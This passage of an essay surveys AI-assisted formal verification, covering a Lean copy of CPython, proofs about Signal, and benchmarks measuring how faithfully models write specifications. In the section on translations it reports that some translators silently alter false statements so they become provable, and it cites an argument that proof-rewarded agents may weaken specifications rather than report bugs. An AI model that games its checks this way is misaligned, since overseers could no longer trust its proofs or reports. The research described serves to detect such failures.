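Verifying an interpreter for the whole of Python would require a precise definition of the language, which doesn't exist. Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython* that, in practice, "Python" means whatever the standard interpreter, CPython, does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each function. By 9 November they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

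Somebody could use such a copy as the specification for a new interpreter. But a faithful copy includes CPython's bugs, so people would first have to decide which odd behaviours are mistakes and which are features that existing programs rely on.

### Verified translation

*Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, contains 1,276 definitions and theorem statements that build on one another. In Theorem's lf-lean project, AI models translated nearly all of them into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The old code supplies the specification for this task, so these proofs fully establish that the new code is correct.

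Theorem built a tool, rocq-dove, that reads the Rocq source and automatically generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so no one wrote a specification for each translation by hand. Rocq-dove treats two statements as equivalent only if their parts also correspond. If it were enough for both statements to be true, a model could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "1 = 1", provided that the compiler really was correct.

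The models translated and verified 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the 39 that remained, six were very difficult and held up the other 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that experts would have needed three person-months for the translation and another 2.5 person-years for the proofs, and claims that verification was more than 350 times faster.

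That factor depends on an estimate of how long people would have taken, and it includes only the 15 hours spent on the six hard statements, not the time spent building rocq-dove. But even if the true factor were a tenth as large, the saving would be substantial. And rocq-dove doesn't have to be rebuilt for other Rocq projects, since it can generate specifications for them too.

Breaking the work into pieces was essential. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some depend on as many as 61. No model succeeded in translating a statement together with more than nine of its dependencies. Theorem gave the models the already verified pieces, so each new task covered only one statement.

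Translation is an unusually favourable kind of synthesis because the old program serves as the specification. Theorem expects the same approach to work for making a program faster or reorganising its code, where the new version must also do exactly what the old one did. If developers trust the old version, they can upgrade it safely with little human effort. But the method gives them no specification for behaviour that no earlier program had.

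### Signal

The messaging app Signal is a more demanding test, because the goal is to prove that a real product protects its users' secrets. On 21 April 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a project to verify both the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*). More than 100 million people depend on the protocol, which sets the rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages.

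The foundation treats Signal Shot as a challenge to the whole field and is also paying for some of the work, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. At the time of the announcement, the proofs covered individual components. In slides for the launch, Tegmark (2026) showed a map of the dependencies in libsignal, Signal's main code library, and work on functions from its newest component, which protects conversations against future quantum computers. These functions perform operations such as addition and multiplication in a special number system. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes a parallel effort that uses Verus to prove that dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, is correct.

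Google DeepMind then reached a large part of the goal by another route. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented a team of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal's unmodified machine code on 10 November. Earlier researchers had proved that protocol designs were secure, or that parts of an implementation calculated the right values, but nobody had connected the two kinds of proof for the unmodified code of a widely used protocol.

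The properties are ones that users would care about. Forward secrecy, for example, means that an attacker who steals a phone's current keys still can't read older messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again some time after the theft. An AI agent drafted the formal versions of these properties under human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs alone and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The summary of the company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, puts it at over three million.)

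EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that AI agents verified a small command-line program, built with libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The work took four weeks. The proofs leave out key generation and assume that the underlying encryption methods are hard to break, which nobody knows how to prove. Against an attacker with a quantum computer, they show only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret.

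To check the specification, the team reintroduced two old bugs into test versions of the program. In each case, the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the security theorems. The specification is therefore strong enough to rule out both bugs, though two bugs are a small sample.

Signal's programmers had already written the code, so none of this is synthesis either. But it is relevant to the proposal to deploy verified programs, because it shows that agents can now prove demanding properties of software at the scale of a real product. If the specification already exists, writing new code to meet it might even be easier than verifying existing code, because a synthesiser can write code that is simple to verify. The new code would also have to be fast and compatible with everything around it.

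### Keeping a proof up to date

Software changes constantly, and its proofs have to change too. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* compares proofs with ordinary code and observes that many changes to a program also change its specification. Suppose a verified payment program guarantees that a transfer alters two account balances and nothing else. If the bank decides to record every transfer in a log, that guarantee becomes false. Someone has to decide what the new guarantee should be before a machine can prove it.

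Proofs about machine code are even more sensitive to change. A new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source code, and the old proof doesn't apply to them. Lim and colleagues say it would help to generate proofs with less effort and to reuse them when several programs share a component.

But machines can do most of the repair. In the Anthropic project, each time Claude fixed a bug, the software produced a new theorem and Claude proved it, without a person rewriting the proof. Langley suspects that with enough automation, programmers may not need to worry nearly as much about how they structure their proofs. Most of the expense of a small change like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year would then be for computing. The Beneficial AI Foundation already rechecks its proofs about dalek automatically during normal development, so a broken proof at least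 doesn't go unnoticed.

### Waiting for the proof

Proofs written by AI can still take a long time. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that agents needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days to prove that 22 of the functions in liblzma, a library for reading compressed files, use memory safely. That is an average of 72 sessions and about three days per function.

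Seventy days is acceptable for a library that rarely changes, but it would be a serious problem for a company that has just discovered a security hole and wants to release a fix the same day. The company could release the fix first and prove it correct later, but its customers would be running unverified code in the meantime. A government rule that hardware must refuse unproved programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, would prohibit releasing the fix before the proof. People would have to keep using a program with a known hole until the proof was ready, unless the rule had an exception for emergencies, which attackers would try to exploit.

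Delays appear to be shrinking. In July 2025, the blockchain company Category Labs spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction its network accepts can pay its fees, and noted that coding agents were much less effective then. Sixteen months later, DeepMind's agents spent four calendar weeks on Signal. The Signal task is far larger, though the two are too different to compare precisely.

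Checking proofs also takes time and memory. Langley warns that complicated proofs can make a checker use vast amounts of memory. In the liblzma project, a second group of agents rewrote parts of the finished proofs to make them faster to check.

### What people still have to read

People still have to read the theorem, even when a computer checks the proof. Microsoft is verifying new Rust code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows and the Azure cloud service. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people must carefully review and test the formal specification of each algorithm to make sure it matches the published standard.

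In the Signal project, people had to trust about 26,000 lines, including the security properties and the model of the processor. The proof is 250 times longer, but at 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would still need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read the trusted lines. Other projects can reuse the processor model, so later reviewers may have less to read. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human inspection.

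The liblzma project divided the work similarly. Agents wrote and repaired the proofs, while people kept control of the models and of each function's preconditions and postconditions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proof to specification and modelling. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because the verification company they work for sells expertise in specification and modelling, but the other projects support it.

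Theorem's approach is the most promising way to reduce the work of reviewing specifications. People review a specification generator once and can then use it for any number of programs. The fuzz-test project benefited in the same way, because all 239 statements came from one general rule, "the harness never fails". So far, both examples concern a narrow kind of requirement. When each program has its own purpose, people have to read each specification.

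### Who would pay for it

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification remained rare. Some languages lack the necessary tools, including COBOL, an old business language that is still widely used. Where tools exist, using them has been costly. And even after someone produces verified code, others may not adopt it.

AI helps much more with the first two problems than with the third. A discouraging example is cJSON, probably the most common C library for reading JSON, a standard data format. *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, by the security researcher Joshua Rogers, reports security issues in the library, several of which other people had already reported, in some cases years earlier. A few of those earlier reports included a fix that nobody had merged. Maintainers who don't have time to accept a fix of a few lines are unlikely to take on a new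 specification and a proof that they must keep up to date.

Part of the trouble is that customers can't easily see the benefit of verification. A verified library and an unverified one look the same in ordinary use, and the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen. The company that pays for the proof also gets only a small share of that benefit when the library is free and thousands of other companies use it.

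The incentives to verify software seem to be improving. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that the number of verification start-ups is growing rapidly and argues that the rising risk of cyberattacks makes their work more valuable. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, makes a broader economic argument that if AI makes writing programs very fast, companies will gain little from writing them even faster and will have to compete on correctness. That is plausible, although companies could just as well compete on features and accept the bugs, as they usually have.

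The strongest evidence comes from the verification work that organisations have paid for. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how Signal worked with the verification company on its quantum-resistant protocol from the start of the design. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* commits the company to verifying new algorithms in a library it ships to customers. Both chose cryptography, where a single mistake can expose everybody's data and a published standard already describes most of what the code should do.

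## Writing a specification that says what is wanted

Reviewers of a specification have to notice what is missing from it, which is difficult even for a task as familiar as sorting a list of numbers.

### The sorting example

An obvious postcondition for a sorting program is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 2, 3] meets this condition, but so does the empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would therefore pass, with a very short proof. The essay *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* mentions a version of this specification written as a data type, in which a function takes a list of integers and returns a "sorted list". On its own, that type also permits the same program.

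The fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring equally often in both. If the output only had to contain the same values as the input, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. With both conditions, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output.

Many users would want more than this specification requires. Suppose a user sorts email by sender and then by date. A "stable" sort keeps messages with the same date in their previous order, so each day's messages stay grouped by sender, but the specification allows them in any order. It also sets no limit on running time, so a program that tried every possible ordering until it found the right one would still be provably correct. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so at a billion a second the program could take 77 years.

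### Four faults

A specification is faulty when it differs from what the user wants in a way that matters. It can leave some behavior open, such as how the program breaks ties, if the user doesn't care about it.

| Fault | Sorting example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output only has to be in order | A program that returns an empty list passes |
| Too strong | Each number must be smaller than the next | No rearrangement of [2, 2] is acceptable |
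| Impossible assumptions | The input must be longer than itself | Every program passes |
| Model that doesn't match the code | The model compares numbers, but the code compares text | The proof is valid, but the program puts 10 before 9 |

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification too weak if it accepts an input–output pair that the user would reject, and too strong if it rejects a pair that the user would accept. A faithful specification accepts exactly the pairs that the user would accept. No tool can check this automatically, because only the user knows which pairs those are, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out.

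A specification can be both too weak and too strong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition is too weak because it covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a program could turn "a" into "Q" and still satisfy it. The precondition is too strong because it excludes valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

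A postcondition that is too strong is usually the least dangerous fault, because the proof fails and somebody investigates. But an overly strict precondition makes the proof easier. For example, a sorting program that may assume its input is already in order can return the input unchanged. In the extreme case, Pre(x) is false for every x, so "if Pre(x) then Post(x, p(x))" is true whatever p does. Verifying the code that calls the program would expose the problem, because it would be impossible to prove that the precondition holds, but unverified callers need no such proof.

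### Specifications for single functions

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI agents could write faithful specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The agents received each problem in English and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The researchers then ran each specification on hidden test cases. To count as faithful, a specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from contestants trying to break one another's programs.

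Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. Without the tests with invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% instead of 57.8%.

A model that could write a program couldn't always specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, and approved 49 of 191 that had failed the tests.

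Some of these failures matter less than others. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in Lean, includes a task whose input lists must contain no duplicates. A model gave the precondition as "True", which permits every input. Any program proved correct under that precondition handles more inputs than it needs to, so the main risk is that no such program exists. In another task, a model's specification did not forbid leading zeros in a number, so a program that wrongly returned 012 instead of 12 could still meet the specification.

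*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 13,716 attempts by AI to write the specification, the code and the proof together, across 762 tasks. Of the attempts that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks, which looked for empty specifications, ran test cases, and compared the specification with a reference. One accepted specification was for a function that should return a shortest list from a given collection. It fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9].

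The comparison with the reference uses logic instead of examples. P and Q are the precondition and postcondition that the AI wrote, and P₀ and Q₀ are those in the reference. Verus tries to prove four implications: P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q. If it proves all four, the specifications are equivalent. In the shortest-list example, Q ⇒ Q₀ fails because [9] satisfies Q but not Q₀, so the AI's postcondition is too weak.

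A failed proof attempt doesn't establish that the specifications differ, so the share that were faithful is probably higher than 42.3%. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged that 36 of them probably contained defects. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

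Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They asked six models to specify 164 short Python exercises in Rocq. A specification passed only if a prover showed that it accepted hundreds of correct results and the researchers found no proof that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 exercises, or 28%.

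That score reflects the prover as much as the specifications. Experts wrote and reviewed their own specifications for the same exercises, and only 50 of those passed the tests with correct results when the same model was the prover. By this measure Gemini was nearly as good as the experts. Its more obvious weakness was the language, since 36 of its 164 specifications didn't compile.

### Translations that become easier to prove

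Researchers have studied faithfulness most closely in mathematics, where AI systems translate statements in ordinary language into Lean. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had checked and used a language model to make a subtly wrong version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions, and a prover then tried to prove or refute the results. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the prover can prove the translation, the translator has changed the meaning. The paper calls this failure "silent correction".

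One wrong step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, which made the assumption impossible and the false conclusion provable. When the step had the correct value, Kimina declared x a real number.

All four specialised translators made many silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most prone to hide errors. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections considerably less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training a translator to produce correct Lean proofs makes it more likely to correct errors silently. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar danger in software. They argue that an agent rewarded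 for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the specification instead of reporting a bug.

Using compiler feedback to correct a translation can also change its meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean can't compile that statement, so the translator revises it until it compiles, and may remove the student's mistake. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

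Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this effect on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each graded it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of another system's translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
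|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(An earlier version of the study gave 89.5% and 60.5% for the agent, and other writers still cite those figures. A single judge, GPT-5.2, graded the two newest models.)

Compiler feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement. Adding it alone to GPT-5.2 raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. Human reviewers examined all 67 of the full agent's rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong. One of these concerned a set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses. If a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as zero, so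 the set containing only the zero matrix met the assumptions, and the translated theorem was false.

Newer models seem to have closed much of the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured in the GPT-5.2 agent for textbook statements. Two AI reviewers checked the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that the judge had rejected, and found real errors in only four. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training because they are public. Research papers are harder to formalise. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalised 20 of them with a GPT-5.6 model. Every project compiled without gaps in its proofs, but in one of the papers, for example, reviewers judged only 28 of 32 items faithful.

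### Models of whole systems

A proof about a large existing system often concerns a simplified model of its code, which introduces the fourth fault. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI to model eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for describing programs whose parts run at the same time. They recorded what each system did when it ran, then checked whether the model allowed the same steps and had the safety properties that the system should have.

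SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+* reports a later run with newer models. Nearly all the leading models scored close to 100% on syntax, but they averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on satisfying the required properties. They did well on simple locks and badly on systems that coordinate several computers.

When the team asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft, it reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model described Raft reasonably well but had very little to do with Etcd's code. In ZooKeeper, another such system, servers vote for a leader, and each new vote from a server replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's model kept both votes, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. The model also ignored messages from a later round of voting, whereas the real code updates its round number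 and then processes them.

Coding agents that can explore the source code do much better. Specula, an agent the same team built for this work, gets full marks on matching the code and on the required properties. But the benchmark compares a model only with runs that somebody recorded. One recording never included one of a lock's operations, so the test couldn't detect a mistake in the model of that operation.

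### Why a chat program is harder than a cipher

For most of these benchmark tasks, somebody had already decided what the right answer was. The same is true of a cipher, because a published standard defines the exact output for every key and message. Requiring only that decryption recover the original message would not be enough, since a program that leaves every message unencrypted would pass. An operating system kernel is much larger, but it offers other programs a limited set of operations, and its designers have to settle how each one behaves before anyone can rely on it.

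A chat program raises questions that nobody has settled. If two people send messages while their phones are offline, in which order should everyone else see them? Should a new member of a group be able to read old messages? What happens to a reply when the original message is deleted? Even "secure" is ambiguous, because deleting a message from everybody's phone protects a sender who made a mistake but also lets an abusive sender destroy evidence.

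Even a small component requires many such decisions, and a prover can't make them. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. They note that before proving anything, engineers have to choose whether the goal is memory safety, a guaranteed order, or freedom from delays caused by locks. Engineers must also decide what happens if the computer runs out of memory.

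A chat program also depends on software that its developers don't control, such as the phone's notification service, a database and perhaps a payment provider. Any proof about the program relies on assumptions about how these services behave, and any of these services may change without warning. The interface changes too, often because users didn't like the previous version. DeepMind's proofs about Signal avoided most of these problems by covering a small command-line program for two people.

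Developers can still specify some properties of such a program. Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layouts, argues that most programs have many specifications at different levels rather than a single one for the whole program. Developers of a chat program could prove that only members of a group receive its messages, and separately that no button covers the text, while leaving the button's colour to a designer.

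### Is a sufficiently detailed specification already code?

Some programmers doubt that specifications save any work. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, objects to claims that AI agents can generate software purely from specification documents. It argues that these claims rest partly on the misconception that such documents are simpler than the code. An agent has to guess any decision the document leaves out, and writing a document that includes every decision means doing much of the programmer's job.

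Whether this is true depends on the task. A specification can be much shorter than the program when recognising a correct answer is easier than finding one. A specification for sorting needs only two conditions, even if the algorithm is elaborate. A specification for factoring a number n only has to require two whole numbers above 1 whose product is n, but fast factoring programs use very deep mathematics. For compression, one line can require that decompression restore the original data, though that line doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller. In all these cases, most of the code exists to make the program fast, and the specification can leave out how it does so.

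The advantage disappears when a program consists mainly of arbitrary rules. A tax calculator has to contain every rate, threshold and exemption, and so does its specification. There may be no deeper principle to derive them from. If the specification is about as long as the program, reviewers have little reason to expect it to contain fewer mistakes.

The ratio of specification length to code length varies widely among the systems in SysMoBench. The ZooKeeper component has 5,360 lines of Java and an AI-written model of 141 lines, while a simple lock has 186 lines of Rust and a model of 219 lines. These models are an imperfect measure because they omit some details by design and may omit others by mistake.

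Even experts put small programs into their specifications. In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 40% of the human-written specifications used recursive functions, which Rocq can run. Rewriting these specifications without recursive functions made them longer, harder to read and harder to prove things about. A simple program can make a good specification if its correctness is easier to see than that of the program people will use. In the primality example from Feng and colleagues, counting every divisor would be slow but easy for almost anyone to understand.

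If the specification were the finished program itself, proving that the program matches it would be trivial and worthless. A specification that fixes every detail of a program full of arbitrary decisions comes close to this, but many algorithms have specifications much shorter than their code. Verified synthesis saves the most review where the specification is short and the program is long.

### Asking the user

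If only the user knows what the program should do, an obvious remedy is to ask the user. *Intent Formalization* (2026) proposes methods that range from simple tests, which rule out likely misunderstandings, to complete specifications. Evan Miyazono, a supporter of provably safe AI, has called for a much better interface for writing specifications in a request published by Foresight Institute. He suggests that software could sort the states a program can reach into clusters, which might separate intended from unintended behaviour.

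The evidence that asking questions helps is weak so far. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that asked up to three or up to ten questions before writing each of 189 specifications in Lean. The results were mixed, with the largest losses in postconditions. An answer can clarify the English description but still be missing from the Lean version. A simulated developer with access to a reference solution answered the questions, whereas real users may not have thought about them or may change their minds after seeing the program.

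Showing people a finished specification doesn't fully solve the problem either. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a study in which people who had learned a verification tool through their coursework rated specifications for 14 functions. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the reference specifications and those from two AI systems. The AI systems may have done very well, or the raters may not have been able to tell the difference. When Zhang and colleagues asked three specialist reviewers about doubtful Lean translations, even they disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict only about 70 to 75% of the time.

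Concrete examples are easier to judge than formulas. Somebody who can't read logic will still notice that a sorting program shouldn't turn [3, 1, 2] into an empty list. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes how Alloy, a modelling tool, can draw situations that a specification allows or forbids, so that a subject expert can spot any that are wrongly allowed or forbidden.

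### Testing the specification

Engineers can also test a specification before they write any program. To test a sorting specification on the input [2, 1, 2], they could list the correct output, [1, 2, 2], along with wrong ones such as [], [1, 2] and [2, 1, 2]. The specification "the output is in order" accepts [] and [1, 2], so it is too weak. Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input leaves only the correct output.

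*SpecRL* (2026) describes a method that automates this for existing functions. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, and the specification's score is the share of them it rejects. For example, a specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list would accept 7 for [3, 5] if it required only that the result not be negative. The method uses these scores as a reward for training models to write stronger specifications.

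In a stricter test, the verifier must prove from the specification alone that a given input produces the expected output. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows no other output for that input. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that a combination of models using such tests succeeded on all 64 tasks in a comparison with earlier work, which had succeeded on 87.5%. The tests avoid the problem that an altered output may also be correct. For example, a function that can return any shortest list in a collection may have several correct answers.

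Another method is to alter the program deliberately and check whether the altered version still meets the specification. DeepMind's team did this with two old bugs in Signal. A score based on many small alterations needs careful interpretation. In the letter-swapping example from *Spec-Harness*, the score correctly ranked an exact postcondition (0.94) above the faulty AI-written one (0.36). But the empty specification scored 0.09 instead of zero, because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated range check in one altered program. The score also did not show what to repair.

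Tests catch many faults in specifications but miss others. In the study by Wang and colleagues, test cases rejected 23.6% of the specifications in files that Verus had accepted. Of those that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Tests also can't reveal that a sort should be stable unless someone thinks to include two messages with the same date.

Another check compares the specification with the English request, clause by clause. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, built a system that writes C code and its specification together, repairs them until the proof succeeds, and then makes this comparison. On three benchmarks, 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% of its results passed both the proof and the comparison. For a simpler system that made only one attempt, the figures were 5.5%, 44.3% and 6.5%. The comparison requires the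 specification to keep a substantial part of the request, but not all of it.

### Starting from existing code or a standard

When a program already exists, AI can infer a specification from it. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for C. The system first plans which functions and loops need a specification. When a proof fails, it can strengthen the specification of an earlier function that the proof depends on. It also reviews specifications that pass, because a weak one is easy to verify. On 50 programs from real projects, the system scored 96.8% for correctness and 89.0% for completeness.

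Those are strong results, but a specification inferred from code includes the code's bugs, as the Lean copy of CPython did. Finding those bugs requires a second source of rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent infer rules from both the code and the documentation of Python libraries, then search for inputs that broke them. A broken rule may mean the code has a bug, or the agent may have misunderstood the documentation.

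Published standards offer a more independent source, and many of the verified cryptographic programs rely on them. A reference implementation can help test a standard. The talk *Specification-driven design* recommends writing one from the specification alone, then comparing its behaviour with the real system's. A disagreement may reveal a bug in either program or an ambiguity in the document. If programmers consult the existing code while writing the reference, they may copy its mistakes, and the comparison won't reveal them.

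Tolmach and Klaus similarly recommend checking a formal model by running it and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Where possible, they would also replace the AI translator with a fixed set of translation rules. An error in a rule may affect every program translated with it, but correcting the rule fixes them all, whereas an AI translator may make different mistakes each time.

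References and standards can be wrong, as libcrux and the audit of the vericoding benchmark showed. They also exist only for tasks that somebody has already described carefully, so a company inventing a new kind of chat program has no standard to copy.

### Properties that are easy to state

Supporters of verified software can answer much of this by pointing out that many valuable properties can be specified without describing the whole program. Memory safety, for instance, means that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. The definition is the same for a cipher, a web browser and a chat program, so experts can write it once and check it thoroughly. Similar general rules forbid division by zero or require that a program eventually finish. Anthropic and Theorem's project shows that AI can prove that many real libraries follow simple rules of this kind.

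Such proofs would prevent serious attacks even if nobody could specify the rest of the program. They also avoid the need to infer intentions from code, because hardly anyone wants a program to corrupt its own memory. Ma, Wang and their co-authors tested their system on 811 properties of existing C programs, many of them safety rules. It proved 604, while the best earlier system proved 523.

General rules, however, prevent only the failures they were written to cover. Memory safety didn't stop a false file header from crashing the compression library lean-zip. According to a report quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the bug came from a missing specification, since nobody had limited how much memory the program could request. Engineers can add such a rule for other programs to reuse, so the list of easy properties can grow, though often only after somebody has found another way to cause harm.

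The reply is also stronger for existing code than for code an AI has yet to write. An existing program already does something useful, and a proof of memory safety makes it more trustworthy, whereas a synthesiser could satisfy the safety rule with a useless program. Developers could also give the synthesiser a request in English and a set of tests, and it might produce a good chat program. But the proof would cover only memory use, so the program could still send a message to the wrong person.

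## Tasks for which nobody can write the specification

The designers of a chat program could decide who should receive each message and write the rule in a formal language. For other tasks, such as recognising faces, translating sentences and reading X-rays, nobody can define a right answer in terms a proof checker could use, even though people do these tasks every day.

### Faces, sentences and X-rays

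A greyscale photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high is a list of 10,000 numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A program that recognises Ada takes such a list and answers yes or no. Its postcondition would be "the answer is yes exactly when the picture shows Ada", but nobody knows how to define "shows Ada" in terms of the 10,000 numbers. Switching on a lamp changes nearly all the numbers even though the picture still shows Ada, while replacing her with her sister may change far fewer.

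Even a perfect definition of Ada's appearance would not always settle whether a photograph shows her. If she has an identical twin, the same 10,000 numbers could come from a photograph of either woman. A program must give the same answer to the same input, so it could not be right about both photographs. The correct answer depends on who stood in front of the camera, and the input doesn't contain that fact.

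An engineer could instead specify the right answers for 50,000 labelled photographs. A program that stored those photographs and their answers, and returned no for everything else, would meet this specification. Requiring the program to agree with a trained network would cover every possible picture, but the network's mistakes would become part of the specification. Requiring agreement with most people who know Ada is closer to what users want, but a checker can't evaluate that without a formal model of those people.

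Translation depends on knowledge of the world. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, so the French pronoun should be "il", because "trophée" is masculine. If "big" changes to "small", "it” refers to the suitcase, and the pronoun should be "elle", because "valise" is feminine. Grammar doesn't determine which noun the pronoun refers to, so a specification would need facts about trophies and suitcases, and about everything else that people write sentences about. It would also have to accept the many good translations of each sentence and reject the bad ones.

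Questions about an X-ray, such as whether a shadow on the lung is a tumour, often have a definite answer, which a biopsy may later reveal. But two patients can have nearly identical X-rays and different diseases, so the most anyone can ask is that the program be right often enough among the patients a hospital sees. Whether it meets that standard depends on the patients as well as the program. Engineers could instead require the program to agree with radiologists, but radiologists sometimes disagree with one another.

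Learned systems do well at these tasks because training requires examples with answers rather than a definition, and people can supply the answers without being able to explain them. Where people could state the rules, programmers had often already written ordinary software, so developers turned to learning for much of what was left. Go is one exception, since its rules define exactly what counts as winning and learned systems still play it far better than hand-written programs. But many of the networks that a verified program would have to replace do jobs for which there is no specification to verify the program against.

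Some properties of a face recogniser do have definitions. An attacker can make a network misread a picture by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. A recogniser N resists this attack at a picture x if N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than, say, 2. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, names this property, "adversarial robustness", as one that a specification of inputs and outputs can express. This specification is weak, though, because a program that answers no to every picture satisfies it.

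### From a network to a program

One proposed way round the problem is export, the conversion of a trained network's knowledge into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small networks. Tegmark was one of the authors, and binary addition, the example from his 2023 talk, was the first task on their list. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network. Such a network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If x_i is the current input, the new hidden state is h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and the output is y_i = g(h_i), where f and g are themselves small networks. MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every test answer right.
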